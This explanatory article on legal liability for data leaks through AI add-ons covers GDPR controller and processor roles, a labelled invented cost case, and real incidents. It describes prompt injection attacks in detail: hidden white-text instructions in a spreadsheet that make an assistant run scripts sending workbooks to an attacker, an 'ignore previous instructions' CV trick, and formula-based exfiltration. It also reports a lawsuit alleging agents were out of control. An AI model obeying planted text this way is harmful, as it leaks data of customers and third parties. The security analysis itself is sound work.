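# Who is liable when a hijacked AI add-on leaks data from another company's platform

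## How a hijacked add-on leaks data, and who is involved

An AI add-on is software that uses an AI model and works inside, or connects to, another company's platform. A typical example is a chatbot in the sidebar of an online spreadsheet. Extensions, plugins and connectors (links through which a chatbot fetches data from services such as email) are also add-ons. An add-on has to read the customer's files to be useful, and often has to change them too. An attacker can use that access to steal data without breaking into the platform or learning anyone's password. The attacker writes instructions into a document, waits for the add-on to read it, and collects whatever the add-on then sends out.

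Several companies are involved in such a leak, and each can blame another. Data protection, contract, negligence and product liability law all help determine which of them has to pay, and the answer can differ between the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### The parties

The *customer* is the organisation that uses the platform and the add-on, such as a clinic or an accounting firm. It decides which files go into the platform and which add-ons its staff may use. The *host platform* is the service where the customer keeps its data and the add-on works. Its operator often also runs a *marketplace*, a store where developers list add-ons and users install them. The *add-on developer* builds and publishes the add-on, and the *model provider* supplies the AI model that the add-on uses. A small developer rarely trains its own model. Its add-on sends the user's request and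 part of the file to the model provider, gets back text or a command, and carries out any command on the platform.

The *affected people* are those whose personal data leaks, such as the clinic's patients. They often have no contract with any of the four parties, and most will never have heard of the add-on.

The four parties may not all have contracts with one another. The customer has one agreement with the host platform and a separate one with the developer. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*, a user's agreement with Google governs the use of Google Sheets itself. A developer that does not own a model has its own contract with the model provider, and it accepts the host's rules to appear in the marketplace. The customer may have no contract with a separate model provider.

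The person who planted the text is the most obvious wrongdoer. But victims can seldom identify that person, let alone collect money from them, so the debate over liability focuses on the companies.

### Access tokens and permissions

A program that needs a person's data on another service could ask for their password and log in as them. IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft from the body that sets many internet standards, lists the drawbacks of this approach. Anyone who breaks into the program gets the password and all the data it protects. The user also can't shut out one program without changing the password, which shuts out every other program that uses it.

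An access token is a digital key that an application uses instead of a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) sets out the standard that Google's services use to give an outside application limited access on a user's behalf. The limits are called scopes, or permissions. According to Google, the application requests certain scopes, the user logs in and agrees, and Google's server issues a token with a list of what it allows. The application then sends the token with its requests. A token for the user's calendar does not give access to the user's contacts. Tokens expire, but an application can obtain a refresh token, which it uses to get new ones.

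The developer chooses which permissions an add-on requests. According to *Authorization scopes for Editor add-ons*, Google's guide for developers of add-ons to its document and spreadsheet editors, the developer lists these permissions, called scopes, in the add-on's settings file. Google then shows the user a one-sentence description of each when the add-on first runs. For years, users generally had to accept all the requested permissions or not use the add-on. In 2025 Google introduced a consent screen that lets users accept some permissions and refuse others, starting with scripts and unpublished add-ons. Google (2025) gave the example of a user who gives a script access to their spreadsheets but not their forms.

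The developer, the host and the user all shape what an add-on can reach, and each may later have to explain their choices. The add-on's access token sets what its holder may do and for how long, but it doesn't record why the holder makes a particular request. A host therefore cannot tell from the token alone whether a request to read a workbook began with the user or with text written by a stranger.

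### Prompt injection

The AI model behind a chatbot produces text by repeatedly predicting what should follow the text it has received. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of the spreadsheet all reach the model as one stretch of text, called the prompt. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in the material the model reads, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares this to phishing, in which a fraudulent email tricks a person into giving away sensitive information. Prompt injection tricks the model instead, and the person using it may notice nothing.

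David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives an example from recruitment. A recruiter uses an AI system to score CVs. One candidate adds hidden text to a CV, telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the system does so. Security specialists call this *indirect* prompt injection, because the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system and only wrote something that the system would later read. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to the models themselves, which do not enforce a boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. (How far a developer can nevertheless reduce the danger is a large part of what counts as adequate security.)

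David C prefers to call such a system a "confusable deputy". A deputy is a program with more authority than the person manipulating it. The stranger who wrote the hidden text has no right to open the customer's files, but the add-on does, and it holds a valid token to prove it. When the model treats the stranger's text as an instruction, the add-on sends the platform a formally valid request, and the platform answers it. The attacker never needs to have the token, unlike in the better-known breaches in which thieves steal tokens or insert malicious code into an update.

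The last step is *exfiltration*, sending data to someone not entitled to it. To do this, the add-on needs a way to reach outside systems, such as a script that contacts the attacker's server. Without one, a hijacked add-on could still damage files but would have trouble leaking them.

### ChatGPT for Google Sheets, May 2026

On 27 May 2026 PromptArmor, a company that sells risk monitoring for AI products, published *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*, which demonstrates the whole sequence. The add-on it tested puts ChatGPT in a sidebar of Google's online spreadsheet. OpenAI had launched the add-on weeks before, and users had already downloaded it more than 185,000 times.

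In the demonstration, a user working on an internal financial model imports an outside data set that contains instructions in white text on a white background. The user asks ChatGPT to help add the new data to the model. ChatGPT reads the hidden text along with the figures and runs an external script that the attacker controls, using the permissions the user has granted to the add-on. The script sends the financial model to the attacker's server. It then searches the stolen data, finds a link to a budgeting workbook, takes that too, and keeps following links until it has taken 12 workbooks from the account.

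The add-on's "Apply edits automatically" setting governed when a person had to approve an action, but the attack worked even with automatic edits switched off. The "stop" button in the sidebar did not halt scripts that were already running. PromptArmor also used such scripts to cover the sidebar with an attacker's imitation of ChatGPT, which could record everything the user typed or ask for login details.

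How much a customer was entitled to expect from the approval setting is debatable. Its name refers to edits, and a script can copy data out of a workbook without editing anything. Still, a customer who has told an assistant to ask before acting could reasonably expect it to ask before running a stranger's program. The user's own conduct is also debatable. Some readers of the disclosure objected that the request in the demonstration had told ChatGPT to follow the step-by-step workflow in the imported sheet, so the user had in effect invited it to follow whatever instructions the document contained. A defendant who wanted to shift part of the blame to the customer would probably start with this objection, though PromptArmor called the request benign, and following the notes that come with a data set is an ordinary thing to ask of an assistant.

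It is also unclear which permissions the user had granted. In April 2026, before the disclosure, the add-on's page in the Google Workspace Marketplace, Google's store for such software, listed four: to view and manage spreadsheets in which the user had installed it, to show and run outside web content in sidebars and prompts, to see the user's main email address, and to see the user's personal information. For text documents, Google uses almost the same "installed in" wording to describe a permission limited to the current document. A user who read that list would hardly expect a script to access a dozen workbooks. PromptArmor attributes the script's reach to permissions the user had granted but does not list them, and the store page does not show which permissions were in force during the test. In a real dispute, this would be one of the first facts to establish.

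PromptArmor reported the flaw to OpenAI by email on 8 May and received an automated reply the same day. It wrote again on 12 and 18 May but says it received no further reply. It went public 19 days after its first message. PromptArmor also complained that OpenAI's documentation did not warn users that the model could run privileged scripts or that planted text could manipulate it. The help page still did not mention prompt injection in July.

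After the disclosure became public, a member of OpenAI's security team wrote in an online discussion that the company had missed the report because of a gap in its process for handling them. The employee said OpenAI had since removed the model's ability to generate code in Apps Script, Google's language for automating its office software, and expected this to eliminate the risk. The company was also reconsidering how it isolates the add-on and reviewing similar features in its other products. This reply supports PromptArmor's account, which otherwise rests on the word of a firm with a commercial interest in such findings. It also suggests that OpenAI could close this particular route by limiting what the model can do, without solving prompt injection in general.

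All of this was a researchers' demonstration. PromptArmor did not report that anyone had used the flaw against a real customer, so there were no known victims to compensate or losses to divide. But the number of potential victims was growing quickly. The Google Workspace Marketplace showed more than 205,000 installations in early June and more than 3 million by 10 November. PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* also describes similar flaws in spreadsheet assistants from Anthropic and Ramp.

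The disclosure is also limited as a guide to liability. Google was the host platform and ran the marketplace, while OpenAI both developed the add-on and provided the model. Nobody therefore had to decide whether the fault lay in the model, which followed the hidden text, or in the add-on, which let the model run scripts. If separate companies supplied the model and the add-on, that could be the main dispute between them.

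### An invented case with four separate companies

The following case and all its figures are invented. It uses the same mechanism as the PromptArmor demonstration, with a different company in each role.

A customer with 50 users pays $30 per user a month for an AI add-on, which comes to $1,500 a month or $18,000 a year. The add-on developer is independent. It runs the add-on on a model from a separate model provider, and the add-on works inside a host platform that belongs to a fourth company. One day an employee opens a document that contains injected text. The add-on obeys the text and sends the personal data of 40,000 people to an attacker, at the following cost:

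| Cost | Amount | Per affected person |
|---|---|---|
| Response and notification | $600,000 | $15 |
| Compensation | $2,000,000 | $50 |
| Fine | $400,000 | $10 |
| Total | $3,000,000 | $75 |

Response and notification includes finding out what happened and informing the people affected. For simplicity, the compensation figure assumes that all 40,000 people receive $50 each. In reality, some would never claim, and courts might award others more or nothing.

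The loss is about 167 times what the customer pays for the add-on in a year. The developer's price was never high enough to cover that, and the model provider's share of the $18,000 is smaller still. The customer bought a convenience for 50 employees and exposed 40,000 people who had no say in the purchase. Whichever party has to pay can argue that the amount is out of proportion to what it earned or spent.

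### Four questions inside "who is liable?"

The question of who is liable for a leak can mean any of four things, and the answers can differ for the same incident.

*Who is fined?* A regulator can fine any party that broke a rule, such as a duty to keep personal data secure. It can fine more than one party, and the affected people do not receive the money. In the invented case, the fine is $400,000.

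*Who compensates the affected people?* The $2 million falls under this question. These people often have no contract with anyone involved, so they need another legal ground for a claim, such as data protection law or negligence. They also have a practical reason to choose a defendant that can pay, because a $2 million judgment against a developer with a handful of employees may be worth very little.

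Whether a company can recover its losses under a contract depends heavily on the wording. A customer that has spent $600,000 on its response will look at its agreement with the developer, and the developer will look at its own agreement with the model provider. A company that is clearly at fault may still owe its customer almost nothing if the customer accepted terms limiting the company's liability, but those terms would not normally bind an affected person who never signed them.

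The party that pays first may be able to pass some of the cost on. Suppose a leak costs $3 million in total. A regulator fines the customer $400,000, the customer spends $600,000 responding to the leak, and the affected people obtain $2 million in compensation from the developer. The customer has then paid $1 million and the developer $2 million. If their contract requires the developer to reimburse the response costs, the customer's share falls to $400,000 and the developer's rises to $2.6 million. If the developer then recovers half of the compensation from the model provider, the developer's share falls to $1.6 million and the model provider bears $1 million.

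As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have answered any of these questions for a leak caused by injected text, so lawyers have to argue much of the law from older cases about other kinds of breach. Litigation over security incidents caused by AI systems has begun, however. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California state court in September 2026 over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its AI agents were out of control and failed to rein them in. That claim is about a company's control over its own agents, so the court will not have to decide who is liable for text that an outsider planted in a customer's document.

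## What compromised extensions and plugins can and cannot show

Because there is no ruling on injected text, lawyers will look to the nearest precedents, which are incidents since late 2024 in which browser extensions and business plugins exposed their users' data. Some of these incidents had hundreds of corporate victims. People call all of these add-ons "hijacked", but they use the word for four different events, and the blame falls differently in each.

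### Four meanings of "hijacked"

Some add-ons are *malicious from the start*. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two Chrome extensions, with more than 900,000 users between them, that copied a legitimate AI sidebar made by the company AITOPIA. The sidebar worked as promised, but every 30 minutes the extensions also sent the user's ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations and the address of every open tab to the publisher's server. Users had agreed only to the collection of anonymous analytics data. The publisher is plainly at fault, and anyone with a copy of the extension can inspect its code to show what it did, but the publisher is hard to identify because it hid behind a website-building service. A victim may therefore seek compensation from Google, which runs the store and had given one of the extensions a "Featured" badge. The extension still had the badge after OX Security reported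 both on 29 December 2025. SecurityWeek later found that both were no longer in the store.

In a *poisoned update*, the developer is honest, but an attacker publishes an altered version of the add-on under the developer's name. Browsers usually install updates automatically, so the user does nothing wrong and notices nothing. Among the companies involved, the developer is the first to blame, because it lost control of the account or key needed to publish. The altered version remains on users' machines, and investigators can compare it with the genuine one. (The attackers who hijacked a chatbot on Ticketmaster's payment page in 2018 also did it by changing the supplier's code.)

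In an attack with *stolen tokens*, the attacker takes the access tokens that the developer stores for its customers and uses them from another computer to request data from the host platform, without altering the add-on. The first fault normally lies with whoever let the tokens be stolen, usually the developer. The most useful evidence is the host's log of requests, which shows when each request was made and the internet address it came from.

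The last possibility is prompt injection, in which an uncompromised add-on follows instructions that an outsider has planted in a document. Nobody has broken into the developer's systems or altered its product, so it is much less obvious who was at fault first. The developer let the model act on text from a stranger, the model provider supplied a model that could not reliably distinguish instructions from data, and the customer's employee may have opened the document. The main evidence is the document, if it hasn't been edited or deleted, and any records of the prompts and replies that the developer and model provider keep. The host's log may contain only ordinary requests from an authorised add-on.

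Some injections leave a clearer trace. PromptArmor documented an attack on Claude for Excel in which hidden text led the model to insert a formula that loads an image from the attacker's server. The image's address included a summary of the confidential figures. An investigator could find the formula in its cell unless someone had removed it.

### Poisoned updates: Cyberhaven and Trust Wallet

Cyberhaven sells software that stops employees from moving company data to places where it doesn't belong. Cyberhaven's Chrome extension can block someone from copying files out of an important database into an insecure tool, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024). On 24 December 2024, the extension itself leaked data after hackers compromised it.

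Ting (2024) gave the company's account three days later in *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it*. An attacker phished an employee's login for the Chrome Web Store and used it to publish a malicious version of the extension. It was active for just over 25 hours, and any Chrome-based browser that updated itself in that time received it. The code could copy cookies and logged-in sessions, which can let a thief into an account without the password. The attacker seemed to want logins to social media advertising and AI services.

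Cyberhaven handled most of the aftermath itself. Its security team discovered the malicious version late on 25 December and took it down. The company notified affected customers roughly ten hours after the discovery. It also notified unaffected customers, published a clean version that browsers installed automatically, and brought in outside investigators and federal law enforcement. Customers had to change passwords and search their own logs. Ting, the chief executive, promised support and openness but did not mention compensation.

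Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton analyzed the malicious version of the company's extension and confirmed Cyberhaven's first technical findings. Days later, *Additional data recently discovered via telemetry gathered by our 24.10.6 extension* (2025) described a second configuration file, containing ChatGPT addresses, that had reached only a tiny fraction of the affected machines. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2025) put the whole campaign, in which Cyberhaven was one of many victims, at more than 35 extensions and 2.6 million users.

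Exactly a year later, an attacker published a malicious version of Trust Wallet's browser extension, which people use to hold cryptocurrency. The company's chief executive, Eowyn Chen, said that the attacker had used a leaked Chrome Web Store key and that the malicious version had passed the store's review (The Hacker News, 2025). The key allowed the attacker to publish without the company's internal approval. Trust Wallet traced the leak to Sha1-Hulud, a November 2025 attack that spread malicious code through widely used programming tools.

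Outside researchers publicly reported the first thefts on 25 December. Trust Wallet prepared a clean version before making its announcement so that users would have something safe to install. That order is defensible, but anyone who logged in during the wait could still lose money. In all, the attackers drained about $8.5 million from 2,520 wallet addresses, an average of roughly $3,400 each.

Trust Wallet then promised to compensate users, which was unusual. It received more than 5,000 claims, about twice the number of affected wallets it had identified, and had to check each one for fraud. The company said it had decided to "voluntarily reimburse" users. A company that pays voluntarily does not concede that it had to, so the payments are weak evidence of what the law requires.

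The losses were also unusually easy to measure, because a drained wallet is missing a definite sum. There is no such figure for a patient whose medical records have leaked. Some developers also couldn't afford to reimburse users.

### Stolen tokens: Salesloft Drift and Gainsight

Salesloft, a sales software company, owns Drift, an AI chatbot for company websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, the platform where they kept sales records and support requests. According to notices on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the security firm Mandiant found that an attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, from March to June 2025. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud servers and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other systems. CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft's September update did not explain how the attacker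 got into the GitHub account.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), written for Google's threat intelligence group, describes the next stage. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. The attacker later deleted the export jobs, but the logs survived.

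Google knew of at least 700 victims, according to The Record's *Salesloft*. Many lost business contact details and the contents of support tickets. Some individuals had more sensitive data exposed. Wealthsimple, a Canadian investment service, said the attacker had accessed customers' government IDs, social insurance numbers and dates of birth. Few of those customers probably knew that the company used a sales chatbot.

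On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every Drift token, and Salesforce removed Drift from its marketplace. Google cut off a separate Drift connection through which the attacker had read email in a few Google Workspace accounts. All three companies sent warnings. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. According to Demand Gen Report's *Clari + Salesloft, 1mind Partner to Advance Revenue Orchestration*, Drift's owner was later moving from Drift to a product from another company, 1mind.

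Neither Salesloft nor Salesforce appears to have announced a reimbursement scheme like Trust Wallet's. Courts may have to decide who pays for thefts from Salesforce customers, since a federal judge in California combined 13 data breach class actions against Salesforce in January 2026 (Daily Journal, *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach class actions in Northern California*, 2026).

Gainsight, whose software helps companies keep track of their customers, had a similar leak in November 2025, but nobody could establish where it began. Salesforce noticed requests that carried Gainsight's tokens but came from internet addresses Gainsight did not use. It cancelled the tokens, withdrew Gainsight's app from the marketplace and notified affected customers. According to *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQS* (Krempges, 2025), Salesforce first named three customers and expanded the list two days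 later. Zendesk, HubSpot and Gong switched off their connections to Gainsight as a precaution.

Estimates of the damage differed widely. Google was aware of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce accounts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gainsight breach compromises major tech firms' Salesforce instances* (2025). Gainsight's chief executive, in *Supporting Our Customers and Community* (2025), knew of "only a handful of customers" whose data had been affected. Both could be right, because a stolen token that still works exposes data even if the thief never takes any.

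The dates are uncertain too. According to FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, Salesforce confirmed unauthorised access between 23 October and 19 November. Parameswaran, Gainsight's chief technology officer, wrote that the attackers tested about 250 tokens on 22 October and began using the working ones on 16 November. The difference could matter to a customer that has to work out which records were exposed and when.

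People claiming to be the attackers emailed Mandiant a file of 285 tokens, the newest from August 2023 and the oldest from October 2017. By late November 2025, only about 23% of them still existed in Gainsight's systems, which suggested that the attackers had an old copy. Parameswaran concedes that the tokens could have come from Gainsight or somewhere outside its control. The investigators found no evidence of a leak from Gainsight, but its logs went back only one year. Gainsight proceeded as if the tokens had come from its own systems.

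A defendant in court might not cooperate, and a claimant who has to prove that the developer lost the tokens will struggle if the relevant logs expired before anyone knew to look. Stopping a leak can also destroy evidence. Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce, reported a complaint that when Salesforce deleted Gainsight's tokens, it also deleted the records of which users had granted access. Customers needed those records to begin their own investigations.

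Thefts of this kind have continued. In June 2026 Klue, a market intelligence company, found an intruder in the systems that connected it to its customers' Salesforce accounts. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reported that the customers included the security companies Huntress and Tanium.

### Context.ai and Vercel: a customer that was not a customer

Context.ai released AI Office Suite, a consumer product, in June 2025. Its AI agents could write documents, build spreadsheets and act in the user's other applications. An employee of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, signed up with a work Google account and chose "Allow All" when asked for permissions.

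The trouble may have begun in February 2026, when password-stealing malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer. The security firm Hudson Rock discovered the infection, according to The Hacker News (2026). Context.ai said in its *Security Update* (2026), published on 19 April, that it had found an intruder in its cloud servers in March. It hired investigators, informed one customer and closed the product. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens. Closing a product's servers does not cancel its tokens, because Google's servers, which accept those tokens, are still running.

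Vercel (2026) described how the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, moved from there into the employee's Vercel account, and then into Vercel's internal systems. The attacker read customers' environment variables, which are settings that an app needs to run and often include passwords and keys. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as "sensitive" so that nobody can read it back. The attacker read variables without that mark, which Vercel called "non-sensitive" even though it told customers to replace them urgently.

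Vercel notified the customers it had identified, found a few more in a wider search, and closed the incident on 16 October. The hacking group ShinyHunters claimed responsibility, and someone allegedly offered the data for $2 million, according to RH-ISAC's *Vercel Discloses Unauthorized Access to Internal Systems; ShinyHunters Claims Responsibility*. Trend Micro marked the sale as unverified. It also reported that one customer said OpenAI had warned them about a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's bulletin. If that account is right, OpenAI noticed part of the breach before Vercel disclosed it.

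The two companies then disagreed about who was responsible. Vercel wrote that the incident "originated with a compromise of Context.ai". Context.ai replied, in effect, that Vercel was not its customer, that one employee had signed up and granted all permissions, and that Vercel's own settings appeared to have allowed this. These accounts are compatible. The theft happened at Context.ai, but the employee's choice and Vercel's settings determined what the stolen token could access.

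Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* attributes this gap to how companies define a vendor rather than how they buy from one. A company that vets only the suppliers it buys from will miss a tool that an employee adds with a work account. The definition would also matter in a lawsuit. If the employee's click bound Vercel to Context.ai's consumer terms, those terms might limit what Vercel could recover. Otherwise, Vercel would have to sue without a contract.

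### Testing the comparison with injected text

These incidents give the customer in the invented case some support for arguing that the add-on developer should pay for the leak of 40,000 people's data. But the argument depends on facts that an injection case may not share.

At Cyberhaven, Trust Wallet, Salesloft and Context.ai, and possibly at Gainsight, an outsider obtained a login, a key or a set of tokens that the developer was supposed to protect. The claimant can then make the familiar complaint that the developer's security was poor. In a prompt injection case, those protections may all have worked, so the claimant has to criticise the product's design instead and ask why a model that reads strangers' documents could also send data out.

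This could be harder to prove, because there is no phished employee or leaked key, but also harder to excuse. A company that suffers a break-in can present itself as the victim of a skilled criminal, and Vercel called its attacker "highly sophisticated". Hiding white text in a spreadsheet takes little skill. Since OpenAI removed script generation afterwards, a claimant would also ask why the add-on needed it.

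The comparison with poisoned updates fails on a more practical point, because an injection doesn't change the add-on's code. Cyberhaven could tell its customers exactly which version was dangerous and between which hours. In an injection case, the same version is safe with one document and dangerous with the next, so there may be no safe version to go back to until the developer redesigns the add-on. To identify the 40,000 people, the customer has to reconstruct which files the add-on read and what it sent.

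Token theft is also easier for a host to spot than an injection. Salesforce caught the misuse of Gainsight's tokens because the requests came from unfamiliar addresses, and Clari/Salesloft told Drift's customers to treat any connection from outside Drift's published list of addresses as suspect. An injected add-on can pass that test because its requests come from its usual addresses. Gainsight's tokens now change every few hours and work only from trusted addresses, which would hinder a thief using old tokens but would not stop an add-on that follows a planted instruction. A host that misses an injection therefore has a better excuse than one that ignores traffic from strange addresses, though not a complete one, because it might still notice an add-on opening a dozen workbooks in quick succession.

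The customers also acted differently. Cyberhaven's customers had only left automatic updates on, whereas the user in PromptArmor's demonstration imported the hostile sheet. A developer that sells a spreadsheet assistant can hardly treat importing outside data as misuse, at least if it gave no clear warning. It might cite Vercel, where an employee widened the damage by granting "Allow All" to an unfamiliar service, but granting that access is a security decision, which an employer can block, and importing a data set is not one.

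Injected text can come from a well-known company as well as from a criminal whom nobody will find, although the older incidents encourage the assumption that the attacker is such a criminal. Often that will be true, and Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection. But according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions, as part of its measures against abuse. The company said it would stop. If text like that caused a leak, the injured parties could sue the company that wrote it, which they could locate and which would have money to pay damages.

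Broad permissions made the damage worse in the older incidents, and would do the same after an injection. Each stolen Gainsight token opened only one customer's Salesforce account, according to Krempges, while the "Allow All" grant at Vercel helped the attacker get from one employee's account to the secrets of other companies. A developer that asked for narrow permissions, or a customer that refused broad ones, has a point in its favour however the attacker got in.

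The host's power to cut off an add-on is just as useful after an injection. Salesforce could stop Drift and Gainsight for all their customers at once, which no single customer could do. Cancelling a stolen token makes the thief's copy useless, but cancelling an injected add-on's token may stop the leak only temporarily, because the hostile document stays in the customer's files. The leak can start again if the customer reconnects the add-on and someone reopens the document.

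The older incidents offer little guidance on compensation. Trust Wallet chose to pay, for losses it could count. The other companies mostly offered investigations, warnings and new passwords, and left customers to bear their own costs unless a contract or a court required otherwise.

Gainsight's missing logs are probably the most useful warning for a customer. After an injection, the developer or the model provider is likely to hold the records of what the model read and how it replied. Both are possible defendants, and the customer may have no right to see those records without a contract term or a court order. If the hostile document is in a shared file that the attacker controls, the attacker can also delete the hidden text once the data has arrived. A copy saved on the day of discovery could be the customer's only proof of the injection.

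## Controller and processor: who answers for the data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the version the UK kept after leaving the EU, divide responsibility for personal data between two roles. The *controller* decides why and how to use the data, and a *processor* handles it on the controller's behalf. The controller has most of the duties towards the people whose data it is. The processor has fewer duties, including keeping the data secure and following the controller's instructions. After a leak, a party's role largely determines whether it can face a fine or a claim for compensation, and on what grounds.

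### Roles depend on what each party does

Article 4 of the GDPR defines both roles by what a company does. A contract that labels the developer a processor is useful evidence, but if the developer decides to mine its customers' spreadsheets for market research, it is the controller for that research regardless of the contract. A company can be a processor for one operation and a controller for another on the same data. Parties that decide the purposes and means of processing together are joint controllers. Article 26 requires them to agree on who is responsible for what, and affected people can exercise their rights against any of them.

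The leading case on embedded tools is *Fashion ID* (C-40/17), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2019. Fashion ID, a German clothing retailer, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button made each visitor's browser send data to Facebook, even if the visitor had no Facebook account and never clicked the button. Fashion ID had no access to that data. The Court still held that the retailer could be a joint controller of the collection and transmission, because it had chosen to embed the button and gained publicity from it. It was not a controller of what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

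So a customer that installs an add-on can't escape responsibility by arguing that it never saw what the add-on sent. But the ruling limits that responsibility to the operations the customer helped to decide on, and the customer will argue that it had no part in deciding to send its files to an attacker.

Regulators have so far applied the same approach to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), treats an agent as a means that the controller has chosen. The AEPD suggests working out an outside company's role by asking what it would be if the controller did the same work without an agent. A service that receives personal data to perform a task for the controller is a processor, and so is a company that supplies the whole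 agent as a service. An insurer that receives a bill from a clinic's agent is a controller, as it would be if a clerk had sent the bill. A service that only provides opening hours, and can't identify the user, has no role.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is less definite. In January 2026 it named the division of controller and processor responsibilities along the supply chain as one of the new risks of agentic AI. It also said that organisations remain responsible for the agentic AI they "develop, deploy or integrate", which could describe both the developer and the customer. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the ICO says its report is not guidance, but suggests in it that the burden may fall on suppliers because end users can't always govern these systems. A claimant therefore could not cite that suggestion as a rule, although a developer could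 reasonably treat it as a warning.

### The roles in the invented case

The customer in the invented case is the controller. It collected the 40,000 people's data for its own business, put it in the platform and chose to let an AI add-on work on it. The host is a processor because it stores the data for the customer. The developer is a second processor because its add-on receives parts of the files to help the customer's staff. The model provider is a sub-processor because the developer hired it.

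The host and the developer each work for the customer, and neither hired the other. If the add-on leaks data, the host doesn't have to answer to the customer for the developer's failure, although it may have to answer for its own. If the host had instead hired the developer to build an assistant and sold it as part of the platform, the developer would be the host's sub-processor, and the host would have to answer to the customer for the developer's failure too.

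Some developers aren't processors because they never receive any personal data. For example, an add-on may run entirely in the user's browser and send text straight to the model provider through the customer's own account there. The developer's code controls what leaves the file, but the GDPR's duties for processors would not apply to the developer, and the customer would have to rely on its contract or another area of law. Developers of add-ons that look identical in the sidebar can therefore have very different duties.

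If a business used ChatGPT for Google Sheets to work on its clients' data, Google and OpenAI would normally each be a processor, with no separate sub-processor for the model.

### When the roles change

*The provider uses the data for its own purposes.* If the model provider keeps the customer's prompts to train a future model, it becomes the controller of that training. The AEPD gives retraining as an example of a use unrelated to the original controller's purposes. It says this use may be lawful, but that the customer has to watch for it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has been stricter about private messages. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026), several technology companies had planned to train models on messages that their agents or similar tools could reach, but dropped the plans after the DPC objected that such training does not comply with the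 GDPR.

This change of role may not help a claimant much. Under *Fashion ID*, roles attach to particular operations, so a provider that is the controller of its training is not automatically the controller of a leak that happened while the add-on was editing a spreadsheet. The claimant would have a better case if the attacker had taken the data from the copy the provider kept for training.

*The customer contracts with the provider directly.* The provider is then the customer's own processor, and the developer no longer answers for it. Suppose the provider's failure caused the leak, and the customer wants to recover the $600,000 it spent on its response. Under the original arrangement, it could claim from the developer and leave the developer to pursue the provider. Now it has to claim from the provider. This may help the customer if the provider is better able to pay, but the customer also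 takes on the dispute over whether the add-on or the model was at fault.

If an employee installs the add-on without permission, the customer is still the controller of the data in its files and must still keep it secure. An employee who wants help with a work spreadsheet is doing the employer's work, even if they are breaking its rules. The AEPD took a similar view in its October 2026 advice to people who use AI assistants. *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the AEPD told employees to use only assistants their organisation has authorised, and said that data about clients and patients remains the organisation's responsibility.

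The developer's role is harder to determine here. It may still be a processor in practice but lack the contract that Article 28 requires, which is the fault of both sides. Or the employee may have accepted consumer terms that let the developer decide how to use the data, which would make the developer a controller. The missing contract alone would probably not win the case for the people affected. In *Case C-60/22* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the lack of an agreement between joint controllers did not make the processing unlawful for the purpose of having the data erased. Claimants still have to show that an infringement caused their loss, and an employer that let any employee connect any add-on has made that easier to show.

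### Choosing processors and answering for sub-processors

Article 28(1) allows a controller to use only processors that provide "sufficient guarantees" of appropriate technical and organisational measures. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explained how far this duty extends along a chain of suppliers in *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024). The Danish authority requested the opinion, citing earlier work on public bodies' use of cloud services.

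According to the EDPB, the customer, as controller, should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available, however low the risk. The developer should supply this information without waiting for a request and keep it up to date. The customer must also check the guarantees of the whole chain, more or less thoroughly depending on the risk. It may rely on the developer's information about the model provider, but must ask for more if that information is incomplete or raises questions.

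The customer does not have to read every contract between its processors and their sub-processors, but it should ask for one when it has doubts, for example after news of a breach at a sub-processor. But the EDPB warns that contract clauses alone can't prove the promised measures are in place. For agents whose work could seriously affect people, the AEPD recommends running tests and studying incidents that other controllers have reported. After PromptArmor's disclosure in May 2026, a customer considering a spreadsheet assistant had good reason to ask whether the model could run scripts or contact outside servers without a person's approval.

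This is a lot to expect of a customer that pays $18,000 a year and probably has to accept the developer's standard terms. But the EDPB says in its 2021 guidelines on controllers and processors that a small controller's weak bargaining position does not justify accepting terms that break data protection law. In practice, the customer's only options may be to refuse the product or keep sensitive files away from it. Even a careful customer could face a claim, since the EDPB notes that a controller may still be responsible for unlawful processing after properly verifying its processors.

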